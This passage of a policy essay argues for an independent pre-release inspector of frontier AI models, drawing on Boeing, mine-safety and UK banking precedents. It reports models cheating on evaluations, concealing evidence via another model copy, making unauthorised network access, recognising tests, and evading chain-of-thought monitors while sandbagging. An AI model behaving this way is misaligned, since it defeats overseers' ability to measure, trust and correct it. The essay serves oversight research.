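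The rule means that a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date should not also manage the inspector, though it doesn't require inspectors to ignore money, and "sufficient" leaves room for argument. The clause may not cover every American plant in future. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a large package of reforms. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* says the package includes a "streamlined" set of quality rules that companies could use in place of Appendix B. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman hoped to put a final version before the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027.

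To make time pressure on AI inspectors visible, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish, for each new generation of models, how long the system took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. They do not claim that the review must take less time than the build, and they accept that a long review can still be a bad one. They are concerned about what they call review debt, which builds up when a company starts on the next model before it has understood the last. For example, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An inspector with three weeks before a launch could easily have seen the same traffic and approved the release without understanding what it meant.

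Finally, the inspector has to be able to refuse a release without losing their job or bonus. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can dismiss any given supervisor and who pays that supervisor's pension. They cite Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a channel for dissent should have to resolve each concern, not just record it, and that dissenters should be able to stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

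### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows how a carefully designed inspection system can fail without this protection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf because it lacks the staff to examine every part of every aircraft. The FAA used to appoint many of these employees individually. Under an arrangement it extended to Boeing in 2009, Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

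MCAS, a new flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew about the pilot's result but did not tell the agency.

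The committee also obtained a survey of authorised employees that Boeing had conducted in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These people had a formal appointment, technical knowledge and the legal authority of a federal agency, but many of them evidently felt that their managers' opinion mattered more.

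Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the case as a regulator letting a manufacturer check its own aircraft. That is fair, but the committee also blamed Boeing's design assumptions and the FAA's poor grasp of what MCAS could do. An independent inspector with the same incomplete information might also have approved the aircraft. The survey is better evidence of pressure than of what caused the crashes.

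Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer chooses for this work, and it can fine supervisors at airliner manufacturers for interfering with them. An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced opportunities for retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings used to decide who goes on unpaid leave first. A ban on interference is therefore not enough if the people under inspection still influence the inspector's pay.

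### How many faulty releases would an inspector stop?

A simple calculation helps to compare these weaknesses. All the figures in it are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI developers. Let *d* be the share of faulty releases in which the inspector detects the fault, *h* the share of those in which the inspector then holds the release, and *o* the share of those holds that somebody overrides. Then:

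share of faulty releases stopped = *d* × *h* × (1 − *o*)

| Case | *d* | *h* | *o* | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Nobody may override | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Better detection | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Inspector afraid to object | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

Two in three faulty releases still go out under the starting figures, although each figure seems respectable. Abolishing overrides helps about as much as raising the detection rate from 60% to 90%, and it is far easier because it requires changing rules rather than improving tests. If fear makes an inspector hold releases half as often, the inspector stops half as many faulty ones, however good the tests are.

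However, the figures may not be independent. An inspector who knows that nobody can correct a mistake may be more reluctant to hold a release. If abolishing overrides lowered *h* from 0.8 to 0.56, the company would stop as many faulty releases as before.

Holds on sound releases also do harm. Suppose the developer makes 18 sound releases and two faulty ones a year, and the inspector wrongly holds 10% of the sound ones. That produces 1.8 false holds a year before overrides, compared with 0.96 justified ones, so almost two in three holds would be mistakes. Executives who notice this may start to override by habit, which will raise *o* for the justified holds too.

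If they override both kinds equally often, in 30% of cases, the inspector prevents 0.67 faulty releases a year and causes 1.26 needless delays. Leaving aside the cost of the inspection itself, the arrangement is worthwhile if a faulty release does more harm than about two needless delays. A delay of a few weeks is easily justified for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon but may not be for a minor chatbot update, which is a reason to reserve the full procedure for releases that could do serious harm.

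### One person or a committee

In drug regulation, the EU gives the power of release to a person and the United States gives it to a unit, so these precedents alone don't settle which is better. The argument for one person is mainly about responsibility. Everyone knows whom to tell about a problem, and the inspector cannot assume that a colleague has looked into it. One person can also refuse a release without waiting for a meeting.

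One argument for a committee is that the job demands a range of expertise. Another is that one person is easier to flatter, wear down or replace than five. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject major decisions, such as whether to train a new model. She designed the board for a government project whose errors could be catastrophic, where collective judgement may be worth the delay.

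A committee's voting rule matters as much as its membership. Suppose, again for illustration, that three inspectors each detect 60% of faults, wrongly object to 10% of sound releases, and make their mistakes independently. If a majority must object to hold a release, the committee detects 65% of faults, only slightly more than one inspector would, and produces about 0.5 false holds among 18 sound releases. If any one member can hold the release, the committee detects 94% of faults and produces about 4.9 false holds. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour this kind of veto and compare it to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station stops the countdown. In practice, inspectors read the same reports and talk to one another, so their mistakes would tend to overlap and the gain in detection would be smaller.

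Under the EU's medicine rules, when several factories work on a batch, a Qualified Person at each site can sign a confirmation for the steps carried out there, and one Qualified Person certifies the finished product. They must agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who assesses the effect of any deviation. An AI developer could similarly have its biology and computer security specialists sign for their own parts, with the right to refuse, while one inspector certifies the whole. A committee would still be a sensible place to hear requests for an override, since it would have a specific objection to consider.

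### Insider or outsider

An employee can follow a model from early in training, knows which colleagues to ask, and notices when a test is quietly dropped from the plan. Outsiders often arrive late and see what the company has prepared for them. But the company that wants to release the model also pays the employee's salary, and the Boeing survey shows the effect that can have. The Qualified Person has the same problem, and the directive even allows a manufacturer with the right qualifications to take on the role himself.

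Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outsider who works inside the company the power to stop a release, which embedded evaluators lack. This person would not report to the chief executive, and all participating developers would pay into a common fund so that none of them paid its own supervisor. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that astronauts' lives depend on.

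An independent inspector may still be unwilling to use its authority, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An outside inspector also depends on the company for information, and often for expertise.

Independence on an organisation chart may not even produce independent mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, studies software whose authors and checkers both rely on AI models. He writes *b* for the chance that the builder leaves a flaw in a given situation and *t* for the chance that the checker misses it. The share of situations in which a flaw escapes both of them is then:

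average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for the builder are also hard for the checker. Suppose half the situations are easy and half are hard. The builder leaves a flaw in 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and the checker misses 20% of the flaws in easy situations and 60% in hard ones. An undetected flaw then remains in 16% of situations. Multiplying the builder's and checker's average rates of 30% and 40% would give only 12%, because it ignores that the builder's flaws are concentrated where the checker is weakest.

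A company that tested this checker by planting flaws at random would measure a detection rate of 60%, but the checker catches only 47% of the flaws the builder actually leaves. In the calculation for the inspector, lowering *d* from 0.6 to 0.47 reduces the share of faulty releases stopped from 0.34 to 0.26, a difference the organisation chart would not show.

Ghanem argues that the overlap grows when both sides use the same AI model, or models trained on similar data, even if they work for unconnected companies. Experiments on pairs of AI systems provide some support for this, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet measured it directly across building, defending and testing together. He suggests also using different kinds of tools, such as formal proofs, to check for the flaws they can catch. He also warns that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming their own view is no longer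 independent of it. An inspector, whether employee or outsider, should therefore write down their own opinion of the model before reading the developer's conclusion that it is safe to release.

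## What a pre-release inspection of an AI system can establish

An inspector who can refuse a release still has to find the faults. Current methods can often show that an AI model is able to do something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it cannot or will not do so.

### What the inspector would examine

The European Union's Code of Practice is a useful guide to what an inspector should look at. Developers can follow it voluntarily to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. The European Commission describes that part as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

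The inspector would probably start with the test results and ask what the model can do for someone who tries hard. A low score may mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools, stopped early, or counted its refusals as inability. Under the Code, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities, called elicitation, must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools that customers are likely to use. The testers also need, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little about what a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them. The inspector should hold the release if the testers used weaker tools than customers will have, or tested only an earlier version.

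Scores can also be too high, often for reasons visible only in the raw transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did during a test. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal one task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The inspector should check whether the model cheated and should read transcripts that nobody has hand-picked. If the company supplies only summaries, or if cheating could decide whether the model crosses a threshold, the inspector has grounds for a hold.

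The inspector needs to know whether the safeguards would stop a persistent attacker, and even safeguards that block almost every attempt may not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. The best evidence comes from long, repeated attacks on the model and its safeguards in the form customers will get. The inspector should refuse to sign if a known attack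 still brings out an ability that the company relies on the safeguards to block.

Those safeguards do nothing if someone steals the model. The Code requires developers to state which attackers they are defending against. One group it defines is outsiders with the capability of about ten experienced professionals who have several months and up to €1 million. The inspector would look for a register of every device that stores the model, a list of who can reach it, and reports from people who have tried to break in. A copy that nobody can account for would justify a hold. But a hold would not protect a model already on the company's servers, so the inspector would also have to ask for limits on internal use.

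The inspector must also find out what the model can reach, such as files, the internet or other people's accounts. Lists of permissions, network logs and attempts to break out of the test environment would help. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its Astra models more strictly, monitored all their tool use, and paused any work that did not comply with these rules. It also introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. A release should wait if the finished product gives the model access that nobody has tested, or if the logs contain traffic that nobody can explain.

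Finally, the inspector should ask whether the company understands what went wrong with the previous model, because the new one may share the same faults. OpenAI told METR about incidents with Sol inside the company, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The inspector should examine the company's incident log and its analysis of each cause. If the company cannot explain a serious incident, or has not checked whether the new model would repeat it, the inspector should hold the release.

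### Certifying the procedure and certifying the system

After this examination, the inspector could sign a statement that the company ran the required tests on the right version and reported the results accurately, or one that the model is safe enough to release. The first statement can be true when the second is false, just as the crew in *Gerosa* ran their usual test and missed the loose coupling.

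Developers make both kinds of claim. Google's October 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Readers who do not know the thresholds cannot tell from this how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes a claim about the model itself, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

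An inspector can certify that a model is within a safety limit only if the developer has stated that limit, and developers do not always do so. In November 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. In the part about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. An inspector could certify that the exercise took place and that the figures are correct, but not that they fall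 below an unstated limit.

Even with a numerical limit, two competent inspectors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 5.5 was whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work, and Anthropic found that it had not. thezvi challenged a similar finding for Mythos 5.2 because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though one of similar ability.

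### Why a clean result may prove little

The most serious objection to appointing an inspector is that the science is too weak to justify signing any claim that a model is safe. Much of the evidence from 2026 supports this objection.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

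| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If a safety framework required a hold at 50 hours, Sol would pass under the usual rule and fail under the other two, based on the same transcripts. METR considers none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

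A more basic problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. The same blogger describes a large increase in Gemini 4 Argon, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. In one passage, Argon wrote that it must not carry out a "compiler hijack" because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon behaved well that time, but its stated reason might not apply where it expected no researcher to be watching.

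A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, that safe models always pass a test, and that the test catches 80% of the dangerous models that do not recognise it. Let *e* be the share of dangerous models that recognise the test and behave well until it is over. A dangerous model then passes with probability *m* = *e* + 0.2 × (1 − *e*), and the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is:

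0.1 × *m* ÷ (0.1 × *m* + 0.9)

If no model recognises the test, a pass reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If 90% of dangerous models recognise it, a pass reduces that chance only to about 9%.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, may not reliably show an inspector such behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that merely telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Forkast reported that a measure of the model's control over its own reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It also reported that monitors which read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11%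 of cases when OpenAI prompted Astra to evade them. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. GPT-6.2 Astra has since become even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

OpenAI has evidence on the other side. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, less revealing reasoning would also reduce their number.

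METR faced the same difficulty with Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that much less misbehaviour in future models could be concerning, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that traditional pre-release testing cannot settle this question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

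### What an inspector could sign

This evidence is a good reason not to certify that a model is safe, but an inspector could still certify particular checks and state what remains unknown. On 9 September, six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a similar caveat that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A signed statement might read as follows.

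> On 2 June I examined Model A, version 3, with the safeguards it will have at launch. It tried to break into our hardened test network thirty times and failed every time. I read 300 transcripts chosen at random and found cheating in two, which does not change any result. In 41 of the 300, the model wrote that it might be in a test, so I do not know how it behaves when it believes it is not being tested. An outside team found the model more capable in biology than our team did, and nobody has explained the difference. I approve the release to vetted customers only. My approval lapses if we give the model new tools, offer it to the public, or learn of a reliable way around the safeguards.

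Other people could later check almost every sentence of this statement, which they could not do with a bare assurance of safety. The conditions in its last sentence resemble those OpenAI already records, and the Code requires developers to report such conditions to the EU's AI Office.

However, an inspector could list every conceivable unknown to protect themselves and still approve the release, so they should have to say which unknowns are serious enough to prevent or restrict it. The Code offers some help with unresolved uncertainty by requiring a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that fail. Anthropic did something like this with Opus 5.5, when it temporarily used a wider margin against attempts to get around its safeguards.

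The inspector also needs a standard for the tests themselves. The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. Developers can support it with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of transcripts, and checks that the test material was not in the training data. METR's estimates for Sol fall short of this standard because they vary so much with the scoring rule. Simple mistakes can also make results inaccurate. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly.

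A test has external validity if its result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can document how the test differs from real use and how varied the test environments are. A model's ability to recognise tests directly threatens external validity, and repeating the same test would not reduce that threat.

A result is reproducible if other people get a consistent answer with the same data, code and conditions. This standard would help interpret the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's high-level tests showed a slight decline, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. The two evaluators may also have measured different things, and an inspector could check this by asking each to repeat the other's test.

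The Code sets no pass marks. It does not specify how many repetitions are enough, or how often a model may recognise a test before the result becomes worthless. The company would have to set these figures in advance, like the other triggers for a hold.

### Inspecting models that ship every few weeks

The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. In 2026 OpenAI often released models at shorter intervals. It published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June and the Astra card on 3 September, then added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September. It published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

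The longest gap after Astra was 22 days, 16 of them working days. If one inspector had spent 20 working days on each of the four later releases in turn, the work would have taken 80 working days, but only 53 were available. An inspector freed from other duties for the three weeks before each release, as in the notice suggested earlier, would have had almost no time for those duties. Inspection is still possible at this pace because a company can start tests earlier and run them in parallel, but it requires a permanent team with deputies who can sign.

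Under the Code, a developer may skip parts of the assessment if a model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no known differences likely to make it more dangerous. Small increases in risk could still add up over many releases, so the Code normally requires the earlier model to have gone through the full assessment. This prevents a developer from comparing each new model only with the last one that skipped parts of the assessment.

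A change in who can use a model may also require a new inspection. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, OpenAI restricted its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted security teams in November, then put models with comparable capabilities on general sale about two weeks later. OpenAI still planned to reserve the version with fewer refusals for a smaller approved group. An inspector who had approved such a model because its users were vetted would have had about two weeks to decide whether its safeguards were strong enough for unvetted users.

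AI tools could save time by repeating tests, checking that files are complete and searching transcripts for cheating. However, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI also described how a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, and how these actions might look like ordinary work.

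An inspector can guard against this by personally reading a random sample of transcripts. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. If 1% of transcripts contain a problem, five samples give only a 5% chance of including one, while 300 give a 95% chance. At ten minutes each, 300 transcripts would take 50 hours, which is feasible for one important test but not for dozens. AI tools would therefore have to do most of the first reading, and the inspector could draw the random sample from the transcripts the tools marked as clean.

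## What the inspector answers for, and to whom

An answerable inspector has to explain their decisions, and an accountable one can also be penalized for them. Suppose an inspector approves Model A and signs a statement that they read 300 transcripts, and a customer later uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The board asks the inspector to explain. An explanation may be enough if the inspector read the transcripts carefully and reached a sensible conclusion that proved wrong, but most people would expect a penalty if the inspector read 30 and invented the rest. Any penalty ought to depend on how the inspector did the job and on who actually decided to release the model.

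### From a permanent record to a prison sentence

The mildest consequence is a permanent record of the decision under the inspector's name, made even if nobody did anything wrong. In British finance, such a record can follow people from job to job through regulatory references. A former employer has four weeks to answer a request for one, under the *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms behave. A record does not reduce the company's liability, and may increase it by showing that managers read a warning and ignored it.

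An inspector who skips an examination may also lose the job. An inspector who has only annoyed the head of product may lose it too, unless the company has to state which duty the inspector neglected and convince a board committee of it. Dismissal settles the matter only between the inspector and the company, which still answers for the faulty release.

A professional sanction can keep an inspector from doing similar work elsewhere. Under the EU directive governing the Qualified Person, a member state may suspend a Qualified Person once proceedings begin against them for failing in their duties. The manufacturer must still comply with its own licence. AI inspectors are not licensed, so someone would have to create a licence before this sanction could apply to them.

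In American mines, company agents who knowingly authorise, order or carry out a safety violation risk a civil penalty, which is a fine that does not require a criminal conviction. The Federal Register's *Section 110(c) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* (2006) confirms that the rule also covers agents of limited liability companies. The company pays a separate penalty. In one case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over mine penalties, Steen had falsified an examination record by adding entries about a machine's bad brakes. The government proposed a penalty of $3,500 for him and $7,000 for his employer.

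The prison sentences in the mine cases are for lying, not for poor judgement. A Kentucky coal company kept a dust monitor in a first-aid trailer above ground when a miner should have been wearing it underground. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that a court sentenced the company's dust examiner to six months in prison for falsifying samples and lying to officials, and put the company on probation for two years. In West Virginia, a man received a year and a day after admitting he had falsely certified 387 times that he was qualified to examine a mine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A foreman who made up gas readings for an area he had not inspected faced up to five years and a $10,000 fine, Claims Journal (2010) reported. By the same standard, inventing 300 transcripts would be far more serious than misreading one.

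### Mine examiners and the word "agent"

American mine law also shows how hard it is to decide whether an ordinary employee should be personally liable for an inspection. Section 110(c) of the Mine Act applies to a company's directors, officers and agents. The act defines an agent as anyone "charged with responsibility for the operation of all or a part" of a mine, or for supervising its miners. An hourly worker normally has neither responsibility, so the dispute is whether such a worker becomes an agent when the mine's operator designates them to look for hazards.

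The leading case began at a Pennsylvania coal mine in the summer of 1988. Joseph Mantini normally worked on the conveyor belts, but he had the seniority and the state certificate to make the weekly safety examinations while most miners were on holiday. He was supposed to leave his initials and the date at each place he checked. A government inspector found no marks in one area, although Mantini had signed the record book as having examined it. The inspector could not believe the discrepancy, so he did not act on it immediately. The next day he found the same problem in other parts of the mine.

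The operator argued that nobody could prevent such deliberate misconduct. A judge found the company's own negligence to be "nil" and cut the two proposed penalties from $1,100 to $450 each. In *MSHA v. Rochester & Pittsburgh Coal* (1991), the Commission overturned his reasoning. It held that because the law required the company to make the examinations and the company had entrusted them to Mantini, he was its agent while he made them, whatever his rank, and his deceit counted as the company's. The Commission argued that holding employers responsible in this way would encourage them to select, train and monitor their examiners properly. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which enforces the act, investigated Mantini under section 110(c) but took no action against him.

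The Commission reached the opposite result in a case about a Georgia quarry. Jut Anderson led a crew that loaded stone into railway cars. He asked a colleague to release a locomotive's brake so he could clean the scales with its compressed air, but did not tell the loader operator that he was on the track. The operator pushed more cars into the train, and the locomotive hit and killed Anderson. In *Martin Marietta Aggregates*, Riley, Verheggen and Beatty (2000) held that Anderson was not the company's agent. He assigned tasks, but worked under close supervision and could not hire, fire or discipline anyone. The company's penalty stayed at $2,000, although MSHA had proposed $45,000.

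The opinions in that case cite earlier decisions on both sides:

| Case | Worker | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Pocahontas Fuel (1977, upheld 1979) | Hourly miner who made the required examination before each shift | Yes |
| Rochester & Pittsburgh (1991) | Hourly miner who made the required weekly examination | Yes |
| U.S. Coal (1995) | Electrician who could take dangerous machines out of service | No |
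| Ambrosia (1996) | Salaried employee who oversaw repairs and accompanied government inspectors | Yes |
| Whayne Supply (1997) | Experienced repairman who helped less experienced colleagues | No |
| REB Enterprises (1998) | Crew leader who could not hire, fire or assign equipment | No |

The two hourly miners were agents because they were carrying out an examination that the law required of the operator. The electrician's power to stop a machine did not make him an agent. By analogy, an inspector whom a statute required an AI developer to appoint would probably count as the developer's agent, but one it appointed voluntarily might not.

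Agent status bears on a common objection to naming an inspector, that managers will use the inspector as a scapegoat. It exposes the inspector to personal penalties, but it also makes the company answer for the inspector's negligence. If the inspector is not an agent, the company may face lighter consequences, as the quarry's owner did. Commissioner Marks agreed with the result in that case but feared that operators would treat it as "a license to delegate more and more supervisory responsibilities" to ordinary miners. A company can therefore benefit from an inspector who is too junior to count as its agent, as well as from one it can blame.

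Marks asked whether the Commission should make operators answer for every worker's negligence. He noted that this would not change the rules on personal liability, because Congress had set those separately. A law on AI inspectors could divide liability the same way, treating any neglect by the inspector as the developer's own and penalising the inspector personally only for lying or for knowingly neglecting the duty.

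### Would anyone take the job?

Even a remote threat of personal liability may deter people. Riley and colleagues worried that experienced miners would stop guiding newcomers if doing so could make them agents. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, says that no hourly worker has ever been liable under the act's personal penalty provisions. The firm has an interest in reassuring examiners because its clients need people willing to do the job, but Mantini's case is consistent with its claim.

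The firm also distinguishes coal mines from metal and stone mines. The act itself still requires an examination before each shift in coal mines, while the workplace examination in other mines comes from a regulation. Examiners outside coal must now record their findings, so the firm's statement that they did not have to is out of date. According to MSHA's *Examinations of Working Places in Metal and Nonmetal Mines* (2019), the rule requiring these records took effect again in September 2019.

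Some officials have been less reassuring than the firm. In another article, Ogletree Deakins reports that an MSHA manager said workplace examiners performed an "agent-like" function that exposed them to personal liability. Some government inspectors had advised hourly workers to think carefully before taking on the role. The firm warned that this would leave mines with fewer examiners and less varied experience.

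MSHA heard similar fears when it proposed that examiners sign their records. The Federal Register's *Examinations of Working Places in Metal and Nonmetal Mines* (2017) summarises objections from some commenters that a signature would expose examiners to personal penalties, and that it was already difficult to get anyone to accept the role. MSHA replied that signing a record adds nothing to an examiner's duties. It dropped the signature requirement but still required the examiner's name, partly because the operator might need to ask what the examiner had seen. An AI developer would need the name for the same reason. The comments are evidence that some people expected recruitment to suffer, but they do not show that it did.

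An indemnity for honest mistakes, like the one in the notice suggested earlier, can reduce the fear. British financial rules let a firm pay an employee's legal costs in some circumstances but forbid it to pay any fine the FCA imposes on the employee. An AI developer could likewise leave its inspector to pay any fine for a false statement.

### Britain's senior managers

British financial regulation holds senior managers personally responsible, which makes it harder for them to pass blame down. The Senior Managers regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes it as a move from collective responsibility towards the individual accountability that had been lacking after the financial crisis.

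A firm needs a regulator's approval before it gives someone a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk. It submits a statement of responsibilities with the application, listing what that person will be responsible for managing. Like the notice required by *Gerosa*, the statement makes a particular person's duty clear to them. But the regulator has a copy before anything goes wrong, so neither the firm nor the manager can easily redefine the job afterwards.

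Under the duty of responsibility, a senior manager is liable only if the regulator proves that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped that requirement in 2016. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, covers senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail, but only if they knew of the risk and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

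The case of TSB, a British bank, shows what reasonable steps can mean. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, then fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps. The supplier had confirmed in a letter that it was ready, but the PRA found that Abarca had not made sure the bank obtained sufficient assurance of this. An AI inspector who accepts a team's word that its safeguards work would make much the same mistake.

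Fines of this kind have been rare. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA sees the regime mainly as a supervisory tool and acknowledges that enforcement cases take a long time. The regime may work without many fines if managers prepare more carefully because a supervisor knows whom to question. But with so few cases, managers have few examples of what counts as reasonable, and the threat of fines may weaken if regulators seldom impose them.

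The official evidence on the regime's effects comes largely from the firms themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed 120 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and about 95% said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the sample was less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions concerned. The firms were also answering their own supervisor, and all of Reid's interviewees insisted on anonymity because the subject was sensitive. The survey suggests that firms accept the regime, but it does not measure how many bad decisions the regime has prevented.

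The evaluation also found an unintended lack of diversity in recruitment, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. One possible reason is that personal liability makes firms prefer candidates with conventional careers. AI developers would have few such candidates, because hardly anyone has yet had a career inspecting AI models.

In July 2025, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) proposed reducing the regime's burden on firms without undermining its overall effect. The government and regulators aim to halve that burden while keeping individuals accountable, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The regulators made the first changes in April 2026, but the rest depend partly on new legislation.

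As part of the reforms, the government also wants regulators to decide on applications for approval within two months, down from three. The FCA (2026) reported that it already met that limit in 94.7% of cases. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm can use a stand-in and now has 12 weeks to apply for approval. AI developers that release models every few weeks would need a similar arrangement if a regulator had to approve their inspectors. It would be safest for the regulator to approve the stand-ins in advance.

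### Judging the inspection or its result

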